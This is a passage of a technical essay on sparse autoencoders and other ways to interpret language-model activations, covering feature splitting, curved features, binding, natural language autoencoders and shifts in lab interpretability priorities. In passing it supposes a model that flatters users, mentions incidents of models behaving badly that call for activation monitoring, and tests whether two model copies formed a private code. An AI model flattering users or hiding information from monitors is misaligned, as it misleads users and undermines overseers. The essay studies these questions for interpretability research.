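The third prediction is the most surprising because researchers had mostly seen general features disappear as dictionaries grew. Peng and colleagues measured how well single features identified letter prefixes, places and biological species. On average, features from the two largest dictionary sizes did best at every level of these hierarchies.

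In the Gemini model, a general feature for the prefix "a" disappears and then returns. For each two-letter prefix, the table gives the share of inputs that activated the best feature for "a".

| Dictionary size | ah | ab | ap | as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

Peng and colleagues explain this with "molecules", their term for learned directions that combine several atomic ones. Suppose every pet in the data is a dog or a cat. If the dictionary has room for one feature, the best direction is mostly "pet" with a little "dog" and "cat". With room for two, the best choices are "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", so no feature covers all pets. With room for three, the dictionary can have separate features for pets, dogs and cats. The features for "ab", "ap" and "as" in the middle row of the table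 are mixtures of this kind, each containing some of the direction for "a".

The limit on the number of active features also matters. The larger dictionaries in these tests allowed up to 128 active features, while the smallest allowed 32. When the researchers gave the small dictionaries the same limit as the largest, the dip disappeared. A limit that is too low may therefore cause much of the splitting, whatever the size of the dictionary. This agrees with the theory, which requires the right limit, but nobody knows the right limit for a real network.

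### From embedding models to chat models

Both test models produce one vector for a whole text, whereas a chat model uses its activation vectors to work out what to write next. A chat model's vectors may contain extreme activations, intermediate results and details of syntax that matter less for comparing whole texts. Peng and colleagues call residual streams a natural next step.

The postulate may also fit chat models less well. It requires every activation to be an exact sparse sum, but autoencoders leave a substantial part of language-model activations unexplained. Some of that may be due to imperfect training, and some to activations with a different structure, such as curved arrangements of features.

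Researchers could easily train dictionaries of increasing size on a chat model and repeat the three tests, but they would also have to check that the model uses the features. Dictionaries trained on different datasets can have matching features because the texts share a structure, and a match doesn't show what later layers do with those features.

Peng and colleagues found some agreement between networks. They compared features by which texts activated them, and about 11,000 features of the largest Gemini dictionary, or 8%, had close matches in the Nemotron one. The matches included features for mechanical bearings, trade tariffs and comments in computer code. These concepts are unlikely to be accidents of one network, but both networks could have learned them from similar text.

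### Causal tests and known answers

To test whether a network uses a feature, researchers can add it to the activation (steering) or remove it (ablation) and see how the output changes. If a feature represents French, adding it should make the model write French, and removing it should make the model worse at predicting French text. This is stronger evidence than a plausible explanation of the feature, because the effect depends on the rest of the network.

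Ablation and steering results need careful interpretation. Delisle and Tan's cancelling pairs show that ablating a feature can damage predictions by upsetting the reconstruction, even when the feature is an accident of training. Steering needs a comparison with other changes of the same size, because a large enough change in almost any direction affects the output. A feature that mixes several concepts can also pass both tests. Peng and colleagues describe one, from a small dictionary, that combined mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the *Transformers* films. Adding its direction would probably affect several topics, but this wouldn't make it a basic unit of the network.

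A network with known features allows a more direct check. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) uses a transformer whose feed-forward output is always a sum of a few of 8,192 known vectors, with nonnegative coefficients. A sparse autoencoder with 8,192 directions could represent this dictionary perfectly, but transcoders, which learn to predict the layer's output from its input, did better than sparse autoencoders on every measure in every configuration. Sparse autoencoders can therefore fall short even when their assumptions hold, perhaps because training gets stuck in a poor solution. The recovery principle doesn't cover such failures, since it assumes training comes close to the best possible error.

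### Controlling false discoveries

With tens of thousands of features, some will appear to track any given concept by chance. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, addresses this with knockoffs, a statistical method that gives each feature a fake counterpart:

1. Generate a knockoff for each feature, with the same correlations with the other features but no additional information about the labels.
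2. Fit one classifier to all the features and knockoffs together.
3. Score each feature by the size of its weight in the classifier minus the size of its knockoff's weight.
4. Keep the features whose score is at least t, where t is the smallest threshold that satisfies

 (1 + number of scores at or below −t) / (number of scores at or above t) ≤ 0.1

A useless feature is as likely to rank below its knockoff as above it, so the number of large negative scores estimates how many large positive ones are due to luck. The limit of 0.1 means that, on average, at most 10% of the selected features should be false discoveries.

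Enkhbayar applied the method to film reviews and Pythia-70M, testing the 512 features with the highest average activation out of 32,768. The method selected 129, and we would expect no more than about 13 of those to be false. But this guarantee depends on knowing how the features are distributed. Enkhbayar approximated the distribution with a bell curve, which is a poor fit for coefficients that are often zero and never negative.

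The test doesn't justify treating the other 75% of the features as noise or spurious correlations, as the paper does. A feature for place names could be real and have nothing to do with whether a review is positive. The method also tests whether a feature adds information beyond all the others, so it can reject two features for praise if they nearly duplicate each other. It limits false claims about one labelled concept, but doesn't show whether the model uses the selected features.

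### Comparing features with supervised probes

When labels exist, we can also compare an autoencoder's features with a probe trained directly on activations. Gao and colleagues built a first version of this test from 61 yes-or-no tasks, such as identifying a text's language or sentiment. For each task, they found the single feature that best predicted the answer. Larger dictionaries generally did better. Autoencoder features also predicted the answers much better than individual entries of the residual stream, although those entries are a weak baseline.

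A supervised probe that can use the whole activation is much harder to outperform, as *SynthSAEBench* showed. McDougall and colleagues still list comparisons with simple baselines on practical tasks as an open problem. If we already know which concept we want and have labelled examples, a probe is the natural first choice. Autoencoders are more useful for finding concepts nobody thought to label, but a test on known concepts can't directly measure how well they do this.

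Comparing a probe with the dictionary's features can still help locate the dictionary's failures. Suppose a probe reads a concept easily from the activation, but no single feature predicts it. If a few features together do as well as the probe, the dictionary has probably split the concept. If the same probe fails on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activation, the autoencoder has lost the information or made it harder to read.

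## Where a sum of separate directions falls short

Even a perfectly trained autoencoder describes an activation as a list of separate features and their strengths, which can leave out how the features relate to one another. Hierarchies, which MP-SAE was built to handle, are a mild case because general and specific features still have their own directions. Such a list is less suited to describing concepts that lie along a curve or sentences in which two nouns swap roles.

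### Days of the week on a circle

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found the days of the week arranged in order around a circle in the activations of GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. Without searching for days in particular, they grouped the feature directions of sparse autoencoders by cosine similarity, reconstructed activations from one group at a time, and examined the shapes that the points formed. They then ranked 1,000 groups from GPT-2 by how hard each shape was to split into simpler features. The groups for days, months and years of the twentieth century came 9th, 28th and 15th.

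Under one definition, a multi-dimensional feature is reducible if some rotation splits it into statistically independent parts, as latitude and longitude might be, or into parts that are never active together, such as separate features for breeds of dog. A circle is not reducible in either way, because its two coordinates depend on each other and both are usually nonzero. Knowing one coordinate leaves at most two possible values for the other.

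Engels and colleagues therefore replace the single coefficients in the sum-of-features model with short lists of numbers:

x = V1·f1 + V2·f2 + …

For the days of the week, f is a pair of coordinates and V is a matrix that places the circle in the activation space. If every f is a single number, each V is an ordinary feature direction and the model is the same as the original. Activations are still sums in the generalized model, and the researchers accept that their circles are linear in the sense that each lies in a flat plane.

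A circle suits calendar arithmetic. The days of the week are 51.4 degrees apart, so "two days later" is a turn of 102.9 degrees from any starting day. Given prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", Llama 3 8B got 29 of 49 right and Mistral 7B got 31. On the same task with months, Llama got 143 of 144 right and Mistral 125. The researchers moved the circular part of an activation to another day's position and set the rest to its average for the task. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation.

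The experiment shows that the circle represents the day of the week, but a model could read the day from the circle and then do the addition some other way. GPT-2 has the circle but answered only 8 of the 49 questions correctly. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) cites later work by Feucht and colleagues, who found that Llama uses base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts.

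### What a sparse autoencoder does to a curve

Suppose the seven days of the week lie evenly spaced on a circle of radius one, with Monday at 0 degrees and Tuesday at 51.4. Three directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees can reproduce any point on the circle with nonnegative coefficients. Tuesday is then 1.07 times the first plus 0.90 times the second, and none of the three directions stands for a single day. With seven directions, one per day, Tuesday needs only its own direction, with a coefficient of 1. The L1 norm of Tuesday's coefficients falls from about 2 to 1, so a sparsity penalty favours the seven directions.

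The resulting code identifies the day but does not record that Tuesday comes between Monday and Wednesday. Only the angles between the directions contain that information. The cosine similarity is 0.62 for neighbouring days and −0.90 for days three apart.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) call the first arrangement "capture", because one small group of features describes the whole curve, and the second "tiling", because each feature covers a stretch of it. They use "manifold" to mean a curved, low-dimensional set of activations, and call the term "partly convention" and "partly hope". They trained autoencoders on artificial sums of known shapes in 128 dimensions. Capture worked best when about four features could be active at once. When more could be active, many redundant features responded to each point and the individual features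 became less specific. They call this mixture of capture and tiling "dilution", and found that autoencoders tend to end up with it.

They argue that curved features explain several problems with sparse autoencoders. Different training runs can divide the same curve into different features, so the features don't match between runs. Steering with one feature pushes an activation off the curve, and explaining one feature at a time misses the shape that the group forms. The first point fits an experiment by Gerasimov and colleagues, where features that shared a plane recurred less often than the others. But curves can't explain all the instability, since Delisle and Tan traced much of it among the most important features to a single dominant direction.

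A defender of autoencoders can reply that a good reconstruction must preserve the curve, so we only need to find which features belong together. Bhalla and colleagues looked for these groups with an Ising model, a tool from physics, which estimates how strongly each pair of features tends to switch on together or exclude each other. On the artificial data, this recovered the right groups, and decoding through each group reproduced the original shape. They also found that similarity between directions, which Engels and colleagues had used to form groups, isn't always enough to identify them.

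### A ring or seven spokes

If the weekday feature is continuous, activations on the circle between the seven weekday points should also be meaningful. Engels and colleagues found some evidence for this, as "very early on Monday" moved the activation towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" moved it towards Tuesday.

Gupta and colleagues tested the idea on Llama 3.1 8B by moving an early-layer activation around the ring at constant speed. The output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly between days. When they steered near the end of the model instead, the output changed more smoothly, which may explain why an earlier study found smooth changes.

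They also tested whether the gaps between days on the ring represent anything. Clock times shifted the activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the ring, and phrases such as "very rainy" had effects of a similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. A change of the same size in a direction outside the ring shifted the prediction by one to two hours, so the model represents time of day outside the ring.

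Prompts that expressed uncertainty between two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", didn't fill the gaps either. Greater uncertainty moved activations towards the centre of the ring without bringing them closer to the other day. When the prompt made both days equally likely, activations were 21–27% nearer the centre than when it named one day with certainty.

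These results fit the sum-of-features model rather well, since we would expect them from seven ordinary features whose directions lie in one plane and whose strengths fall as the text becomes less certain. The shared plane still needs an explanation, and Gupta and colleagues note that correlations in the training data can produce such a plane. But the days of the week are an easy case for separate features because there are only seven. The same tests could give different results for colour and temperature, which vary continuously and for which Bhalla and colleagues found curved arrangements.

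### Order stored as strength

The strength of a feature normally measures how much of it is present. Róbert Csordás, Christopher Potts, Christopher Manning and Atticus Geiger reported in 2024 that strength can also record position. They trained recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and keep a single activation vector, to repeat lists of symbols. The smallest networks used a feature strength of a different order of magnitude for each position in the list. Csordás and his colleagues called this an onion representation because its layers have to be removed in order.

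Suppose the first symbol has strength 1 and the second has strength 0.1. There are four possible lists of two symbols:

| List | Strength of a | Strength of b |
|---|---|---|
| aa | 1.1 | 0 |
| ab | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| ba | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| bb | 0 | 1.1 |

Every activation here is a sum of two fixed directions, so a sparse code can reproduce it exactly. But no single inner product can identify the second symbol. The two strengths always add up to 1.1, so the four activations lie on a line, and any inner product that isn't constant steadily rises or falls down the table. The second symbol alternates between a and b, so no threshold on the inner product can separate a from b. The network can instead find the stronger symbol, subtract it at strength 1, and read the second symbol from what remains, much as matching pursuit would.

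An autoencoder that treats small coefficients as noise would lose the end of the list. Someone who read the code as "a lot of a and a little b" would also misread it. However, this happened in tiny networks on an artificial task. Larger networks trained on the same task learned linear representations, and a transformer keeps a separate vector for each token, so it has less need to pack a list into one. The onion representation is a counterexample to the claim that every network must store features as separately readable directions, but it is weak evidence about large language models.

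### Visual concepts with holes

Vision transformers divide an image into small patches and compute an activation vector for each. Mencattini and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders often split a concept that covers many patches among several features. A feature for grass may be inactive in parts of a lawn, where other features are active instead.

The loss function does not penalize this, because it scores each patch separately. Shuffling an image's patches would leave the total loss unchanged. This amounts to assuming that a patch's features are independent of its neighbours', which is inconsistent with the activations. In the vision model DINOv2, a patch's true neighbours predicted its activation better than the same number of random patches from the same image did.

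The proposed remedy, Spatial-SAE, splits each code into a smooth part that neighbouring patches should share and a local part for edges and small objects. It penalizes differences between neighbours' smooth parts. If two neighbouring patches of grass have the smooth codes (1, 0) and (0, 1), the squared difference is 2. If both have the code (1, 0), it is 0.

On artificial data, Spatial-SAE recovered the known concepts better in 288 of 300 settings, but it had an advantage because the researchers generated that data from their own model of smooth and local parts. The results on DINOv2 are better evidence. There, Spatial-SAE's features matched concepts more closely with all four types of encoder tested, though the reconstruction lost some fine detail.

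All of this is consistent with the claim that each activation is a sum of features, and Spatial-SAE drops only the assumption about neighbours. Lubana and colleagues, whom the paper cites, make the same criticism of language-model autoencoders, which treat successive tokens as unrelated.

### A thousand animals and fifty attributes

People often assume that features are single numbers, that you can read each one approximately with an inner product, and that the activation is the sum of all the features at their true strengths. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, uses a thought experiment to argue that the last assumption can fail even when the first two hold.

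Suppose a language model represents 1,000 animals in a fifty-dimensional space. Each dimension corresponds to an attribute, such as size or furriness, and each animal's vector is a weighted sum of these attributes. The model uses both the animals and the attributes as features. Some circuits look up facts about a particular animal, so they read the direction for "elephant" or "parrot". Others respond to attributes. One might read furriness to predict trouble for people with allergies, and the "size" direction might also serve for houses and economies.

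We can see the difficulty with the three directions from earlier. Let d1 = (1, 0) be "cute", d2 = (0, 1) "furry", and d3 = (0.6, 0.8) "rabbit". An activation for a rabbit is x = (0.6, 0.8). The inner products read it as 0.6 cute, 0.8 furry and 1 rabbit, and all three readings are right. Now use them as coefficients:

0.6·d1 + 0.8·d2 + 1·d3 = (1.2, 1.6)

The sum is twice x, because the rabbit vector already contains the rabbit's cuteness and furriness. Halving the coefficients to 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 reproduces x but makes every feature's strength wrong. Halving the lengths of the vectors instead works for an ordinary rabbit but not for an unusually cute one.

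Leaving out one kind of feature makes the model look more complicated than it is. With only attributes in the dictionary, a circuit that stores a fact about elephants seems to depend on fifty features, and with only animals, the circuit for allergies seems to depend on a thousand. Including both kinds at half strength makes every circuit look too complicated. For example, half of the rabbit circuit's input appears to come from "rabbit" and half from the rabbit's attributes.

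In the comments, chanind objected that if "elephant" has no vector of its own, it is just a name for a common combination of attributes. In that case, the model couldn't distinguish a small, pink, furry elephant from a rabbit with the same attributes. If the model had a separate label for each animal, a dictionary of labels and attributes would work. Bushnaq replied that the combinations still matter because circuits detect them. Bushnaq thought that adding fifty random dimensions to tell the animals apart should leave the same problem, though that version needed checking.

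Chanind also suggested that a sparse method could choose the right features. Bushnaq replied that animals are sparse but attributes aren't, since any animal has a value for nearly all fifty attributes.

Adam Newgas asked what would happen if further training taught the model the Scrabble score of each animal's name. New circuits would respond to a combination that includes the elephant's Scrabble score, while old ones would still respond to the original combination, so there would be no single elephant feature. Bushnaq agreed this was a real hazard but thought an ordinary feature direction could shift in the same way.

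Logan Riggs came to agree with Bushnaq by looking for the shortest description of each input. A very cute rabbit is easiest to describe as "rabbit" plus some extra "cute", while another input might be simpler to describe by its attributes alone. In our example, the very cute rabbit is 1·d3 + 0.2·d1, which gives (0.8, 0.8). But a circuit that reads cuteness gets 0.8, because the rabbit direction itself contributes 0.6.

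The coefficient 0.2 is how much cuteness we must add to a standard rabbit, and 0.8 is the rabbit's total cuteness. A dictionary can give the first kind of number, but we can't expect it to give the second kind for every circuit. This is again the difference between a feature direction and a probe vector. Activations can still be sums, but a list of coefficients may not contain the quantities the network computes with. Bushnaq guesses that such cases are very common but offers no measurements. The proposed remedy is to break the weights into simple circuits first, then work out the features from the directions those circuits read and write.

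### Who bit whom

The sum of the directions for "dog", "bites" and "man" is the same whether the dog bites the man or the man bites the dog. Thorpe's eight-unit code had the same problem with pairs of coloured shapes. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) surveys ways a network could bind each noun to its role.

The simplest is to transform each noun according to its role before adding:

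x = A·d(dog) + B·d(man) + d(bites)

Let dog be (1, 0) and man be (0, 1). Matrix A puts the biter's vector in the first two entries of a four-entry vector, and matrix B puts the bitten's vector in the last two. If we leave out the verb and add the results, "dog bites man" becomes (1, 0, 0, 1) and "man bites dog" becomes (0, 1, 1, 0).

In 1990, Paul Smolensky proposed the tensor product, which gives each role a vector and multiplies every entry of the noun by every entry of the role. With the role vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), it produces the same four numbers. But the product can be large. A noun with 1,000 entries and a role with 100 need 100,000 numbers. Another method, circular convolution, sums groups of entries in the product so that the result is only as long as the original vectors. The noun we recover is then noisy, so we have to replace it with the closest known noun.

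Transformers keep a vector for each token, so they can also mark two tokens as belonging together by adding the same tag to both. Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt reported in 2023 that language models do something like this when a text gives several people different attributes.

With the first three methods, the representation is still a sum of directions. For a fixed role, each method maps the noun linearly, so "dog as biter" has one direction and "dog as bitten" another. A sparse autoencoder could learn both, but nothing in its code would show that they concern the same animal. The dictionary also grows quickly. Two roles only double the number of noun entries, but binding any of 1,000 adjectives to any of 10,000 nouns gives ten million pairs. With tags, the dictionary can stay small, but finding the relation then requires comparing the codes of different tokens.

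### Computation that no feature names

Lewis Smith makes a broader objection in a 2024 essay, *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*. Smith accepts that networks have many interpretable features but doubts that features and the connections between them are all there is to find. In an example Smith borrows from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, the designer of one chess program says that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". This description predicts the rival program's play well, but the rule isn't written anywhere in the program, and the habit emerges from many other rules working together.

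A language model could also have tendencies of this kind. For example, it might tend to flatter its users without having a flattery feature, and then a search of even a complete dictionary would miss the tendency.

Smith's point is that some facts about behaviour may need a different level of description. A complete list of features and connections would still determine everything the model does, but the raw weights already do that, and people decompose networks in order to understand them. The argument doesn't establish how much of a language model's behaviour is like the chess program's tendency to bring its queen out early. We could learn that only by investigating case by case.

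### Describing an activation in sentences

In May 2026, a team at Anthropic introduced a method that drops the fixed dictionary altogether. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replace the code with ordinary text. They use two copies of the language model they want to study:

1. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of one token's vector and writes a few short paragraphs about it.
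2. The reconstructor, which has only the model's layers up to the one under study, reads the text and produces a vector.
3. Training rewards the verbalizer when that vector is close to the original activation, and adjusts the reconstructor to reduce the remaining error.

The researchers first train both copies on summaries of the text before each activation, because otherwise the verbalizer writes nonsense. At that stage the reconstructions explain about 30–40% of the variance, and further training raises this to 60–80%. These scores aren't directly comparable with those of sparse autoencoders, partly because the researchers rescale every activation to length one.

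Sentences can express much of what a list of features can't. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" are different texts, even though they contain the same words. A description can also mention both a rabbit and its unusual cuteness without counting anything twice. The reconstructor is a nonlinear network, so it doesn't have to add up one vector per word.

Editing the descriptions can also change what the model writes. Just before Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the second line of a couplet about a carrot, the description of its activation mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse and the carrots to cheese, reconstructed an activation from each version of the description, and added the difference to the model's activation. About half the time, the new line ended in a rhyme that fitted the change. Descriptions helped explain, too, why an early version of the model sometimes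 answered English prompts in Russian. They suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker, which led the researchers to faulty training examples with translated prompts and untranslated answers.

But the verbalizer also makes claims that the text doesn't support. It may name a particular king when the text mentions only his dynasty, or quote a sentence that isn't there. Claims about general themes are more reliable than details, and claims that recur at several tokens are more likely to be true. Deleting true claims hurt the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true. Errors are also hard to define. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* gives the example of a description that mentions dogs when the text is a recipe. The description is probably wrong, but we can't rule out that the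 model was representing dogs.

The team tested whether the two copies had developed a private code. Paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points or translating them into French lowered the reconstruction score only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words. But a description that lets a language model rebuild an activation may not explain how the network uses that activation. A sparse code gives an explicit formula that we can check term by term, whereas the reconstructor is a large network that nobody fully understands.

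### A change of priorities

For a long time, Anthropic's interpretability team mainly aimed to break networks into interpretable parts and explain behaviour through the parts' interactions. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that this had changed substantially over the previous year. The team now concentrates on work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on describing models at other levels of abstraction.

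Part of the reason for changing methods is that labs need results sooner. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so Anthropic wants ways to monitor activations directly. It also needs to investigate incidents in which models have behaved badly, and explaining these often requires knowing what a model represented when it acted. Google DeepMind's team had similarly moved a year earlier from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Smith, Nanda, Engels and five others, explains that decision. Needing results sooner is a reason to change methods whether or not activations are sums of features, so these decisions provide little evidence either way.
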